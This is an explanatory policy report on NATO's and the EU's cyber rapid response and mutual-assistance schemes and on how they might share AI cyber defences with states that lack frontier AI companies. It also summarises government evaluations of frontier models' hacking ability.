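# Cyber rapid response teams and cyber capacity building as models for sharing AI defences

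## Helping another state defend its networks: the basic notions

A cyber rapid response team is a group of specialists that one or more states send to help another state deal with an attack on its computer networks. Cyber capacity building is slower work that helps a country become able to defend its own networks by training people, founding institutions, drafting laws and supplying tools. Both practices began well before AI models became good at hacking. NATO and the European Union run schemes for sending help in an emergency, and donor governments pay for training and equipment in poorer countries.

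These arrangements already carry experts and money across borders, and whether they could also be used to share AI tools is an open question. A few companies, mostly in the United States, build the most capable models, known as frontier AI models. Since the spring of 2026, the best of these have been able to take over simulated company networks without human guidance. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix security holes before attackers exploit them. Most countries have no frontier AI company under their jurisdiction. These states outside the frontier neither build the strongest defensive tools nor decide who may use them.

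### What a national team does during an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that lets an outsider make a computer do things its owner never intended. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. The maker publishes the patch, but each owner still has to install it, and attackers do much of their work between those two steps. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, disrupted hospitals across England and hit over 200,000 computer systems worldwide, two months after Microsoft had published a patch for the Windows flaw it used. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) recalls the episode as a lesson for the present. A flaw that the maker does not yet know about has no patch and is called a zero-day.

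Most countries have a national computer security incident response team, or CSIRT. Many of these teams use the older name CERT, which means the same thing here. The team serves the whole country, usually ministries first, then power companies, banks and hospitals. It may sit in a ministry, a telecoms regulator or an intelligence service. Some teams can order an agency to hand over data, but many can only advise.

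Suppose criminals break into a small country's tax office three weeks before the filing deadline. They get in through a remote-access server that is missing the latest patch, copy the taxpayers' records, scramble the office's files and demand money for the key. This is a ransomware attack. The CSIRT's work on it is called incident response and runs roughly as follows.

Somebody has to detect the intrusion. If a sensor or a tip from a CSIRT abroad reveals it while the intruders are still copying files, there is time to stop them before they start encrypting. Otherwise, the staff may not find out until they see ransom notes on their screens.

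Next the team contains the damage by disconnecting infected machines from the network, disabling stolen accounts and blocking the addresses the attackers use. Each step has drawbacks. Disconnecting the main database, for example, halts tax filing for everyone, so the decision needs both someone with authority over the tax office and someone who understands the network.

The investigation overlaps with this. Analysts copy disks, read the logs (computer records of who connected and when) and take the malicious program apart to learn how the intruders entered, which accounts they control and whether they left themselves another way in. A team that skips this work may restore the files and lose them again within days.

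Repair makes sense only then. It involves removing the attackers' programs, installing the missing patch, changing passwords, and rebuilding the systems from backups the attackers did not reach.

The team also warns others by sending the attackers' addresses, the fingerprints of their files and the name of the flaw to CSIRTs in other countries and to the customs service, which may run the same server. These warnings are a large part of the case for having a national team, since a private security firm working for the tax office has little reason to send them.

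### Help for one event and help that should last

The small country may not have enough people for all of this. Its government can ask a neighbour for help, and the neighbour can send six specialists who work beside the local staff for ten days, get filing running again and go home. This is called mutual assistance, which is help that one state gives another on request, usually for a single incident or event, such as an election.

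Alternatively, or afterwards, a donor can fund capacity building, which aims to make a lasting improvement in the state's own ability to defend its networks. A two-year project might train four analysts for the national CSIRT, buy a system that stores logs from every ministry, and help officials draft a law requiring agencies to report intrusions. The project has succeeded if the next attack on the tax office fails because the server has been patched, or if a local team can handle it without outside help.

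A single visit can combine emergency response and capacity building. Emergency specialists pass on some skill when local analysts work alongside them, and many capacity-building projects begin because an attack has frightened a government into asking for help. But the two forms of help work on different timescales and are judged by different standards. Ten days of excellent emergency work can leave a country as vulnerable as it was before, and a training course won't help a tax office whose files were encrypted that morning.

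Either form of help can fail if the recipient lacks absorptive capacity, meaning the staff, authority and systems needed to use that help. The visiting investigators will have little to investigate if the tax office kept no logs, and they may be unable to work during their ten days there if no official can lawfully give foreigners access to taxpayers' data.

### What AI models can do in attack

The clearest measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Others use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks from reconnaissance to full takeover.

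In April 2026 Anthropic, a US developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview and released it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

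*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, reports the same results and adds that the model struggled to penetrate a hardened, actively defended environment. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute concluded only that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The model did fail on Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. When AISI tested a newer version of the same model, it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three.

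A harder test followed on 1 December 2026. AISI had spent five months building a range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for the model to find, and it had stronger controls, including a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff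 had expected the range to hold for much longer.

These conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer would not get the same behaviour. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) relays further caveats from the technical report. No security staff, human or AI, watched the network or responded. Some Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's set-up gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. It is still unknown how the models would fare against a team that notices them and fights back. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, recorded large gains on attacks against current off-the-shelf software and hardware, but the model solved none of the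 tasks in the hardest class.

Real attackers had already begun to use such tools. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used its Claude model for an intrusion campaign, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work.

### What AI models can do in defence

AI defences are AI systems used to find and fix software flaws, detect intrusions, or investigate and repair damage. At the tax office, such a system might have pointed out the unpatched server a month earlier, and might have read the logs overnight during the investigation.

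There is good evidence that AI helps defenders find and fix flaws. AISI let its engineers and security staff use frontier models for two weeks to look for errors in the set-up of a test copy of its cloud platform, and they found and fixed several real ones. The effect is larger among the big software makers. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November 2026 that major providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used on a great many servers, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*, quotes him as crediting AI with speeding up both the finding and the fixing.

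This benefits states outside the frontier too, since anybody can install a published patch. But it also creates a problem for them, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out which flaw the patch removed, and look for machines that still have it. More patches therefore mean more work for whoever runs a tax office's servers, and more known flaws on those servers if nobody installs them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) notes that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

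Some officials expect AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the view of Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A plausible reason is that defenders have more to lose when an AI agent makes a mistake. An attacker whose agent crashes a server may lose an afternoon's work, but a defender's agent that does the same could stop a country from collecting taxes.

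### Why the matter is urgent

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) gives their estimate of when: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The officials urged defenders to use AI to find weaknesses sooner and respond faster, but Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) called the statement light on details and noted that it mostly repeated standard guidance.

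The NCSC went further after the Zero Energy result, in Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The fullest account of the post is in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The agency thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards. It cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. It asked organisations to take whatever they could off the internet and patch the rest within hours, and it judged that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

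The urgency in both warnings comes from a forecast about open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In September, and again in November, Martin reported that officials and experts had seen no rise in attacks to match the surge in patches. But AISI reports that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and the NCSC therefore expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. A developer can refuse a customer or block a request on its own service, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

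That leaves a state outside the frontier perhaps a year. A ministry that cannot patch its systems within weeks will not learn to do so within hours by reading guidance. In June Chatham House described most of the world as shut out of the strongest models and warned that most governments and central banks could come to depend on US firms for their cyber security. It proposed that middle powers coordinate, including by supporting cross-border rapid response teams.

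### Five questions to put to any design

Schemes for helping another state defend its networks differ in their treaties, budgets and staffing. Five questions cover the differences that matter most if the help is to include AI.

1. Who may ask? Some schemes serve only the members of an alliance, and others will hear from any government. It also matters whether the tax office can call directly or must wait for the foreign ministry to sign a letter.

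2. Who decides? One government can say yes overnight, whereas a committee of member states may need a week. A clearing house, which matches requests for help with offers and holds little or no capacity of its own, can only pass the request along and hope. Where the help includes a frontier model, its developer and the developer's home government have a say too.

3. What is delivered? It may be people, money, equipment, training or information. With AI there is a further choice between giving the recipient a model to use and giving it only the results, such as a list of the flaws that a model found in the tax office's software.

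4. Who holds the tool? Under vetted access, the developer or a government approves each organisation that may use a restricted model, and whoever grants the access can end it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which, as Csernatoni and Pawlak recount, in effect disabled them for all customers. A recipient that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not face that risk, though it has to own and maintain the machines.

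5. What remains when the helpers leave? After an emergency visit it may be a clean network and a written report. After a capacity project it should be a team that can do the work. If the four analysts have since left for better pay at a bank, it may be a rack of equipment with expired licences.

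## NATO: matching allies who need help with allies who can give it

NATO, the military alliance of 32 European and North American states, owns very little of the force it can call on. It has a few assets of its own, such as a fleet of surveillance aircraft, but the soldiers and ships belong to the member governments, which decide whether to lend them. *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges* (Crowther, 2026) explains that the same is true of almost all of the alliance's cyber capability.

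This is why NATO's main offer to an ally under cyber attack is a clearing house. A country whose own CSIRT cannot cope sends NATO a request, NATO looks for another ally able to meet it, and the two governments do the work between them. How well this works depends on how many allies respond when asked.

NATO also defends its own networks and sets its members targets for defending theirs. Both activities are easy to confuse with this one.

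### NATO's networks and its members' networks

The NATO Cyber Security Centre in Mons, Belgium, guards the alliance's own systems around the clock. It is part of NATO's technology agency, the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA). According to NCIA's *NATO Cyber Security Centre*, the centre supports the networks that the agency manages and considers requests from anyone else case by case. Members are therefore responsible for protecting their own national systems, such as those of a tax office.

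The legal basis for this division is Article 3 of NATO's founding treaty, which obliges each ally to be able to defend itself. Crowther adds the political reason that members might otherwise neglect their own defences and leave the work to the alliance.

At their 2016 summit in Warsaw, the allies' leaders turned the obligation into a Cyber Defence Pledge. They made seven commitments, including to fund their defences adequately, share information about threats and train their people, and they ordered a yearly assessment against agreed metrics. The published text contains no figures and no penalty for falling short.

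The allies tightened the pledge at their 2023 summit in Vilnius by adding national goals. Christian-Marc Lifländer, then head of NATO's cyber and hybrid policy section, called these "almost minimum requirements", but the goals are classified, according to The Record's *NATO allies’ new cyber pledges to remain classified*. Later meetings offer some clues to their content. By 2024 the allies were developing a "maturity model", a scale for grading how advanced a country's defences are (NATO, 2024). The pledge conference of May 2025 concentrated on energy, transport, communications and water, according to NATO's account.

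Crowther reports a further update in 2026 that requires allies to assess the cyber maturity of every critical infrastructure sector, report incidents within 24 hours, join common exercises and disclose what they spend. He appears to be the only public source for these requirements. Since the 2023 goals are secret, the lack of a published text is little evidence against his account. If he is right, the 24-hour rule would matter most for mutual assistance, because allies cannot offer help with an attack they do not know about.

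### How a request travels

The clearing house is called the Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability, or VCISC. NATO's leaders decided on it in Madrid in 2022 and launched it in Vilnius a year later. Lifländer explained that the pledge covers everything that should happen before an incident, and VCISC covers recovery afterwards.

Suppose the small country whose tax office was hit by ransomware is a NATO ally. Its government can ask for support if it judges the attack to be "significant malicious cyber activity", a phrase NATO has not publicly defined. An attack that halts tax collection three weeks before a deadline might qualify, but the defacement of a ministry's website probably would not. The state has to make the request, so someone in its government must know the mechanism exists and have the authority to use it.

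NATO then links the country with designated counterparts in other allied capitals and helps coordinate what they offer. NATO's examples of this support are malware analysis, digital forensics and threat intelligence, which is what other countries already know about the attackers. Specialists can do this work from another country if the tax office kept its logs and may lawfully send them abroad.

Allies choose whether to respond, and the helpers are national assets, which implies that the state sending them also pays and commands them. The government receiving help keeps control of its own network throughout. NATO's public description mentions no common fund and no vote by the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's senior decision-making body, where all members decide by consensus. Afterwards, the country that received help keeps whatever the helpers leave behind, most likely a technical report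 and some useful contacts.

Czechia ran an exercise from 7 to 11 April 2025 to test whether the capability works quickly enough, and agencies from 20 of NATO's 32 allies took part. Experts from Czechia, Slovenia and Sweden designed the simulated attack, in which several allies faced serious incidents and asked for support through the capability. GovConExec's *NATO Exercise Tests Coordinated Allied Cybersecurity Response* reports the Czech cyber agency's explanation that participants were testing their national procedures for requesting help as well as their cooperation in a widespread crisis. Simulating several victims at once was sensible, because a clearing house is under most strain when likely helpers are busy with attacks of their own. Neither the Czech agency nor NATO has published how long the matching took or how many requests went unanswered.

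### The older teams and the new centre

NATO also has a small reserve of experts it can send to allies. It set up its rapid reaction teams after attacks disrupted government, bank and media websites in Estonia in 2007 and Georgian government websites during the 2008 war. In 2012, AFCEA's *Alliance to Deploy Cyber Rapid Reaction Team* described a planned team of six experts, adjustable to the task, who would carry satellite telephones and forensic equipment and be able to leave within 24 hours. Suleyman Anil, who headed NATO's cyber defence section, said the team existed mainly for nations that struggle to defend their own networks. It would deploy only for an attack at the level of critical infrastructure.

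Accounts differ on who approves a visit. The plan in 2012 was for a management board to consider requests from allies, and for the Council to endorse only requests from outside NATO. Codreanu, in *NATO's Approach to Cybersecurity*, and Crowther both write that the Council approves visits. If so, the 24 hours presumably begin only after 32 governments have agreed. The teams also come from the organisation that guards NATO's own networks, so sending one abroad during a general crisis would leave fewer people to do that.

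There is little evidence about how useful the teams are. *Cyber Rapid Response Teams* (2023), a report from the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zürich, listed the overall effectiveness of the NATO and EU teams as an open question. In the spring of 2025, a NATO team practised protecting NATO's own systems by defending the networks of a naval exercise, Dynamic Mariner, against simulated attacks.

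At the Washington summit in July 2024, the allies agreed to create a NATO Integrated Cyber Defence Centre at the military headquarters in Mons. Its job is to tell commanders about threats and weaknesses, including those in privately owned infrastructure that the armed forces depend on. Crowther describes it as the successor to the existing Cyber Security Centre, due by 2028. Security Delta (HSD)'s *NATO Integrated Cyber Defence Centre (NICC) Visits HSD Campus for Inspiring Exchange* (2026) describes it as coordinating NATO bodies, allies, companies and universities. Neither account describes it as having analysts to lend to a civilian ministry.

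### What the exercises train

Cyber Coalition, an exercise NATO has held every year since 2008, trains countries to share information and ask each other for help. About 1,300 people from 29 allies and seven partner countries took part in 2025, most of them from their own offices. They handled seven storylines, which the organisers kept below the level at which NATO would treat an attack as a case for collective defence. Brian Caplan, the exercise director, told The Record in *Amid rising threats, NATO holds its largest-ever cyberdefense exercise* that the point was "the stronger helping the weaker", and that no country could make sense of the attacks without talking to others.

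According to Fiorenza's *NATO practises collective cyber defence during Cyber Coalition 2025*, this was also the first time the support capability had been part of a larger exercise. Greece, Luxembourg and Montenegro were the only allies missing. In the 2026 edition, participants defended digital systems in their own countries, whereas earlier teams had protected imaginary states. The fictional enemy attacked energy, aviation and railways in Eastern Europe and the Balkans. InternetUA's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, reports that over 1,800 people attended.

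Locked Shields is a live-fire exercise in which attackers actually break into simulated systems while other teams defend them. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, a NATO-accredited research and training body, organises it. In 2025, 17 teams defended 8,000 virtual systems, according to SecurityWeek (2025), and nearly 4,000 people from 41 countries took part. The 2026 edition added problems such as mobile networks, satellite control and electronic voting. NATO's own experts formed a joint team with Norway and Iceland, and NCIA's *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland in world's largest live-fire cyber* (2026) records that the partners began working together in September 2025, seven months before the three-day event, with workshops in three countries. Allies matched during an emergency will not have prepared together in this way unless they met at an exercise beforehand.

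### AI in NATO's own defences

Until 2026, NATO's public statements on AI in cyber defence were mostly about trials and partnerships. In February 2025, for example, the AI company Dataminr offered to help NATO spot threats. At their July 2026 summit, the allies' leaders stated in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) that they were "adopting powerful AI models".

The most specific information came from a supplier, OpenAI, which disclosed in November that NCIA gives NATO's core institutions access to its cybersecurity models through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders who review code, investigate suspicious activity and test repairs. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports use of up to 300 billion tokens a month, a token being a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. That figure is a peak, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses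 AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say which period it covers. The figure also doesn't show how many flaws NATO found. NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, said the agency was still learning what the models cost to run and spoke of using that knowledge to compare suppliers. NATO reportedly also has access to Claude Mythos.

Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, said that annual spending on cyber defence had risen from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars (InternetUA, *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз з боку росії*, 2026). The alliance also uses AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems, according to DiMolfetta and Konkel's *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (2026).

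All of this protects NATO's institutions. NATO's published examples of help between allies date from 2025 and include no AI tools. OpenAI also supplies AI tools to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Poland's national team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the software on MikroTik's network equipment, and MikroTik released fixes. Any owner of that equipment can install the fixes, inside or outside NATO. This is the clearest case so far of one ally's access to AI benefiting the others, though it did not go through the clearing house.

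### Albania, 2022

While the support capability was still a plan, Albania, a NATO member since 2009, suffered one of the most disruptive cyberattacks on any European ally. Hackers linked to the Iranian state had been inside government networks since 2021. The main attack came on 15 July 2022. The hackers copied data from government servers and then began deleting it, and Albania took its websites offline. Nearly 95 percent of its public services ran online, so people could no longer get official documents or pay bills in the usual way. Leaks of confidential files followed, and in September a second attack hit the systems that process travellers and goods at the border. According to Codreanu, Iran's most likely motive was that Albania shelters the Mujahedeen-e-Khalq, an Iranian dissident group.

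Albania first got technical help from companies, hiring Microsoft and the security firm Mandiant. The FBI and CISA, the US cyber security agency, investigated separately. The Middle East Institute notes that all of them reached the same conclusion. In early September Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, the first time a state had done so over a cyberattack, and within days the United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry. The US military also sent about two dozen specialists to Albania on a three-month "hunt forward" mission to search its networks for intruders.

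NATO's own part was small. It issued a statement of condemnation on 8 September, eight weeks after the main attack, partly because Albania had only just named Iran publicly. NATO representatives met the Albanian defence minister that month to assess the damage, but the alliance published few details of any practical aid. Codreanu found that Albania never asked for a rapid reaction team and that NATO did not send one, even though a team was supposed to be on standby. NATO still usually responds to such campaigns politically by condemning them, and the Council issued another condemnation in July 2026 (NATO, *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council of Russia's malicious cyber*, 2026).

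Prime Minister Edi Rama said that his government had considered invoking Article 5, under which allies treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, but decided against it. The public record does not settle why, but NATO's threshold is a likely reason. Since 2014 its position has been that a cyberattack can trigger Article 5 if it does harm comparable to a conventional attack. Paralysed websites and leaked files fall far short of that, and the Albanian government maintained that the hackers had not deleted any sensitive data. Invoking the article would also have required all the other allies to agree that an armed attack had taken place, and a refusal would have been humiliating. Besides, Albania needed people who could clean its networks, and it could get them from Washington without a vote.

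The support capability would probably have changed little for Albania had it existed at the time. It would have given Albania one place to ask for help, and perhaps brought in some European analysts in July, but the country with the most to offer was already helping. It would also have done nothing about Albania's longer-term problem, a lack of money for its own defences. At the summit where NATO launched the capability, Rama complained that the US Congress would not give his country more money to protect itself. The capability would do more for an ally that did not already have a strong partner helping it.

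### What a partner outside the alliance can get

NATO describes the support capability as a service for allies, so partner countries are not entitled to it. A partner may ask for a rapid reaction team, but under the 2012 rules the Council must endorse the request, and any ally can block it. The teams' designers had Georgia in mind as well as Estonia, but Georgia, as a partner, would still need that endorsement.

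Partners have more access to NATO's exercises. Austria, Georgia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Ukraine took part in Cyber Coalition 2025, and Armenia observed, which made it eligible to join the following year. Since 2023 NATO has also invited selected partners to its pledge conferences, and Azerbaijan and Iraq were among those present in 2025. Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea have agreed with the allies on more exchanges between experts, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO, Indo-Pacific partners pledge deeper cyber defence ties in Prague*. These contacts may help a country find support in a crisis, but none of them entitles it to analysts or software.

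Ukraine gets far more, although largely through other channels. Donor governments coordinate civilian cyber aid to it through the Tallinn Mechanism, and *Кіберкоаліція* (2026), in the Ukrainian government newspaper Урядовий кур’єр, puts the sum for 2026 at over €32.4 million. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses OpenAI's Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure, apparently by arrangement with the company. Few other partners could expect that kind of attention, since most are not at war with Russia. The list of partners also favours rich or strategically placed countries, and nothing in the design reaches small states in Africa or the Pacific.

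### The case for a clearing house, and what it lacks

A clearing house is cheap and avoids duplicating what allies already have. Several allies, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, have large cyber forces, and Estonia and the Netherlands have good smaller ones. A standing NATO corps of incident responders would have to recruit from the same limited pool of specialists.

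The design also leaves control with the governments involved. Anyone who investigates an intrusion at a ministry sees its files and learns its weaknesses, so the victim may want to choose which ally does it. The helper may hold intelligence that it would share with one government but not with all 31 other allies. National laws also differ, and a bilateral arrangement can work around an obstacle that would stall a common force. These considerations probably explain why the allies could launch the capability within about a year of deciding to build it.

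However, the capability contains only what members volunteer. Crowther counts the weakness of some allies among the alliance's two greatest cyber challenges, and weak allies request help through the clearing house far more often than they provide it. The burden therefore falls on a few members, which are also the most likely targets in a broad campaign. The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026) reports that Ellermann-Kingombe called for realistic exercises in prioritisation and "surge support" in November 2026, seemingly with this problem in mind. Companies might fill part of the gap, as they did in Albania, but NATO's 2026 partnerships with Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and ESET do not put responders on call. The Brussels Times' *NATO deepens cyber defence effort amid threats to critical infrastructure* (2026) describes them as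 non-commercial agreements to share information and good practice.

With AI, the shortage of suppliers is likely to be worse. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes European allies' adoption of military AI as uneven and the United States as dominant in both the industry and the military use of AI. Most NATO members are outside the frontier. An ally with vetted access to a strong model could not lend the model, but it could volunteer the results if its agreement with the developer allows work for a foreign government. For example, it could run malware found at a tax office through the model overnight and send back the analysis. If Washington restricted foreign access again, as it did in June 2026, the European allies on the register would all lose that capability at once.

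## The EU's Cyber Rapid Response Teams: a shared team that travels

Several EU governments have tried choosing helpers before a request arrives, whereas a clearing house starts looking for them afterwards. In a pooled deployable team, each participating state names specialists who stay on standby for a fixed period, usually a year. One state leads the team for that period, then another takes over. The specialists follow common procedures, train together and are meant to carry the same equipment. A country in trouble still has to ask for them, and the participating governments still have to agree, but they have already settled who might go and on what legal terms.

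The EU's team is a project of Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework for member states to develop military capabilities together. Each government chooses which PESCO projects to join, so a project can begin with a few countries and admit others later.

### How the project works

Lithuania proposed a shared cyber team in 2017 and has coordinated the project since it began in March 2018. The project is called Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security (CRRT). A Dutch-led team was on standby in 2019. Lithuania led the first multinational team in 2020, with six to eight experts from four countries, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence.

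On 4 March 2020 the defence ministers of Croatia, Estonia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania signed a memorandum of understanding in Zagreb. According to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence, the memorandum allows the team to operate across the signatories' jurisdictions and defines its legal status, roles and procedures. The experts may be civilians or soldiers, and they may help remotely or, if necessary, in person. The members declared the team fully operational in May 2021, after an exercise called Alarmex 2021. It was the first of PESCO's 60 projects to reach that stage, according to the European Defence Agency's *Activation of first capability developed under PESCO points to strength of cooperation*.

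Lithuania looks after the project's long-term development, while another member, the "Rotating Participant", runs operations for a year at a time. Romania had that role in 2022 and Croatia in 2023. The participating states form the CRRT Council, which decides whether to activate the team. The Council's chair also rotates every year.

A government that wants help sends a Request for Support. In Moldova and Armenia the request came from the national agency for information security, which knows what its networks need better than a foreign ministry does. In the small country with the encrypted tax office, technical staff could likewise write the request themselves if their government let them. If the Council agrees, it activates the team, and the members decide which specialists are needed and whether they should travel. The team can draw on people trained in incident response, forensics and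 vulnerability assessment, which is a systematic search for weaknesses in a network before anyone exploits them.

The project exists primarily to help its own members. It can also help other EU states, EU institutions, the EU's military and civilian missions abroad, and partner countries. Partner countries have no right to this help, but they have received most of it.

The pool had 8 to 12 experts in early 2023 and 20 to 22 by October 2025, the date of the latest edition of PESCO's leaflet *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security*. The leaflet lists twelve members: Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Slovenia. Finland, France, Greece and Spain are observers. Germany, which has one of Europe's larger cyber forces, is neither a member nor an observer.

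One clear advantage of pooling over NATO's support capability is that the helpers have already met. They take part each year in exercises such as CyberNet and Amber Mist, and the team has also joined Cyber Fortress, a national drill in Luxembourg that Digital Watch's *Cyber Fortress strengthens European cyber resilience* describes. In return, participating countries give up some freedom to choose when to send their experts. If Estonia has promised an expert to the pool for a year, it may have to send that expert abroad when it needs them at home.

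### A common toolkit that took longer than planned

Visiting investigators need sensors to record traffic on the victim's network, machines to analyse copied disks, and a way to share findings with colleagues at home. If experts from eight countries each bring their own equipment, they can lose days making it work together. The project therefore planned a common toolkit from the beginning.

A consortium of companies called Cyber4DE built the toolbox between December 2021 and May 2024. The Baltic Institute of Advanced Technology, in Lithuania, led the work, and the partners included Airbus, Leonardo and Thales. One partner, the Polish software company Asseco, put the total cost at €9.7 million, of which the EU would pay up to €9.3 million. Asseco's *Cyber Rapid Response Toolbox for Defense Use* (2025) describes four parts, called workplace, sensors, back office and cloud services. The design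 emphasises automated detection and the ability to spot anomalies in a network unfamiliar to the user. The second feature helps travelling teams because they don't know what is normal on the networks they visit. For example, a visitor may not know that a payroll server's connection to an outside address every Thursday night is routine contact with a bank.

It is doubtful that the team has ever taken this toolkit on a mission. Lithuania planned to test and approve it in 2024. That November, PESCO described it as in the final phase of development and made its use by the team one of the project's criteria for success. The October 2025 leaflet omits that criterion and describes the common kit as still in development, with the experts using kits owned by their own governments. Such leaflets often reuse old text, so the toolkit may be further along. But in February 2022, less than three months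 after the consortium started work, the European Defence Agency described the teams as already equipped with a common kit, so official descriptions have overstated its progress at least once.

### What the team has done

The Council is known to have activated the team seven times between February 2022 and June 2026, and the team carried out a mission in six of those cases.

| Date | Place | Who took part | Work | Source |
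|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Ukraine | Nobody travelled | Members postponed the deployment | Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence |
| November 2022 | Moldova | Some experts on site, others remote | Vulnerability assessment | Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence |
| March 2023 | Mozambique | Experts sent to the EU's military training mission | Vulnerability assessment | Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence |
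| May 2024 | Moldova | No figure published | Vulnerability assessment | PESCO |
| June 2024 | Lithuania | Seven experts from five states | Search for intruders, vulnerability analysis and standby during the European Parliament election | L24 |
| October 2024 | Moldova | Two teams from eight states | Vulnerability assessment and monitoring during a presidential election and referendum | Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence |
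| June 2026 | Armenia | Experts from eight states | Work on government networks and monitoring during a parliamentary election | Latvian Ministry of Defence |

All six completed missions were preventive. Three were vulnerability assessments alone, and the other three combined vulnerability assessment with election monitoring. Only the activation for Ukraine followed hostile activity against the country asking for help, and it did not lead to a visit. PESCO's 2025 leaflet lists "successfully reacted to cyber incidents" among the project's achievements but gives no date or place. The experts may well have dealt with minor incidents while monitoring elections, but there is no public example of the team arriving after a serious attack to help the victim recover, as its name suggests it would.

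The mission to Moldova in October 2024 is the best documented. Moldovans were voting in the first round of a presidential election and on whether to write the goal of EU membership into their constitution. The team first learned the layout of the government's systems, then worked with local staff to look for weaknesses. They inspected hardware and ran penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in as an attacker would. During the vote they monitored the networks. A few months earlier, the work in Lithuania had included threat hunting, a search for undetected intruders already inside a network.

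Elections suit a team like this because, unlike ransomware attacks, their dates are known months ahead. That leaves time for the request, the Council's decision and the slow work of learning an unfamiliar network.

It is much harder to tell how well the visits worked. The members call them successful or simply complete, and none of the announcements gives the number of flaws the experts found or the hosts later fixed. Some of this secrecy is sensible. *Cybersecurity Support Deployments*, the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's study of 16 missions by various governments, found that states usually publish details only afterwards, because an intruder who knows that a team is coming can hide or leave. But the members could publish a count of fixed flaws a year later without helping anyone attack Moldova. Without such figures, the best evidence that the visits helped is that Moldova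 asked for the team three times.

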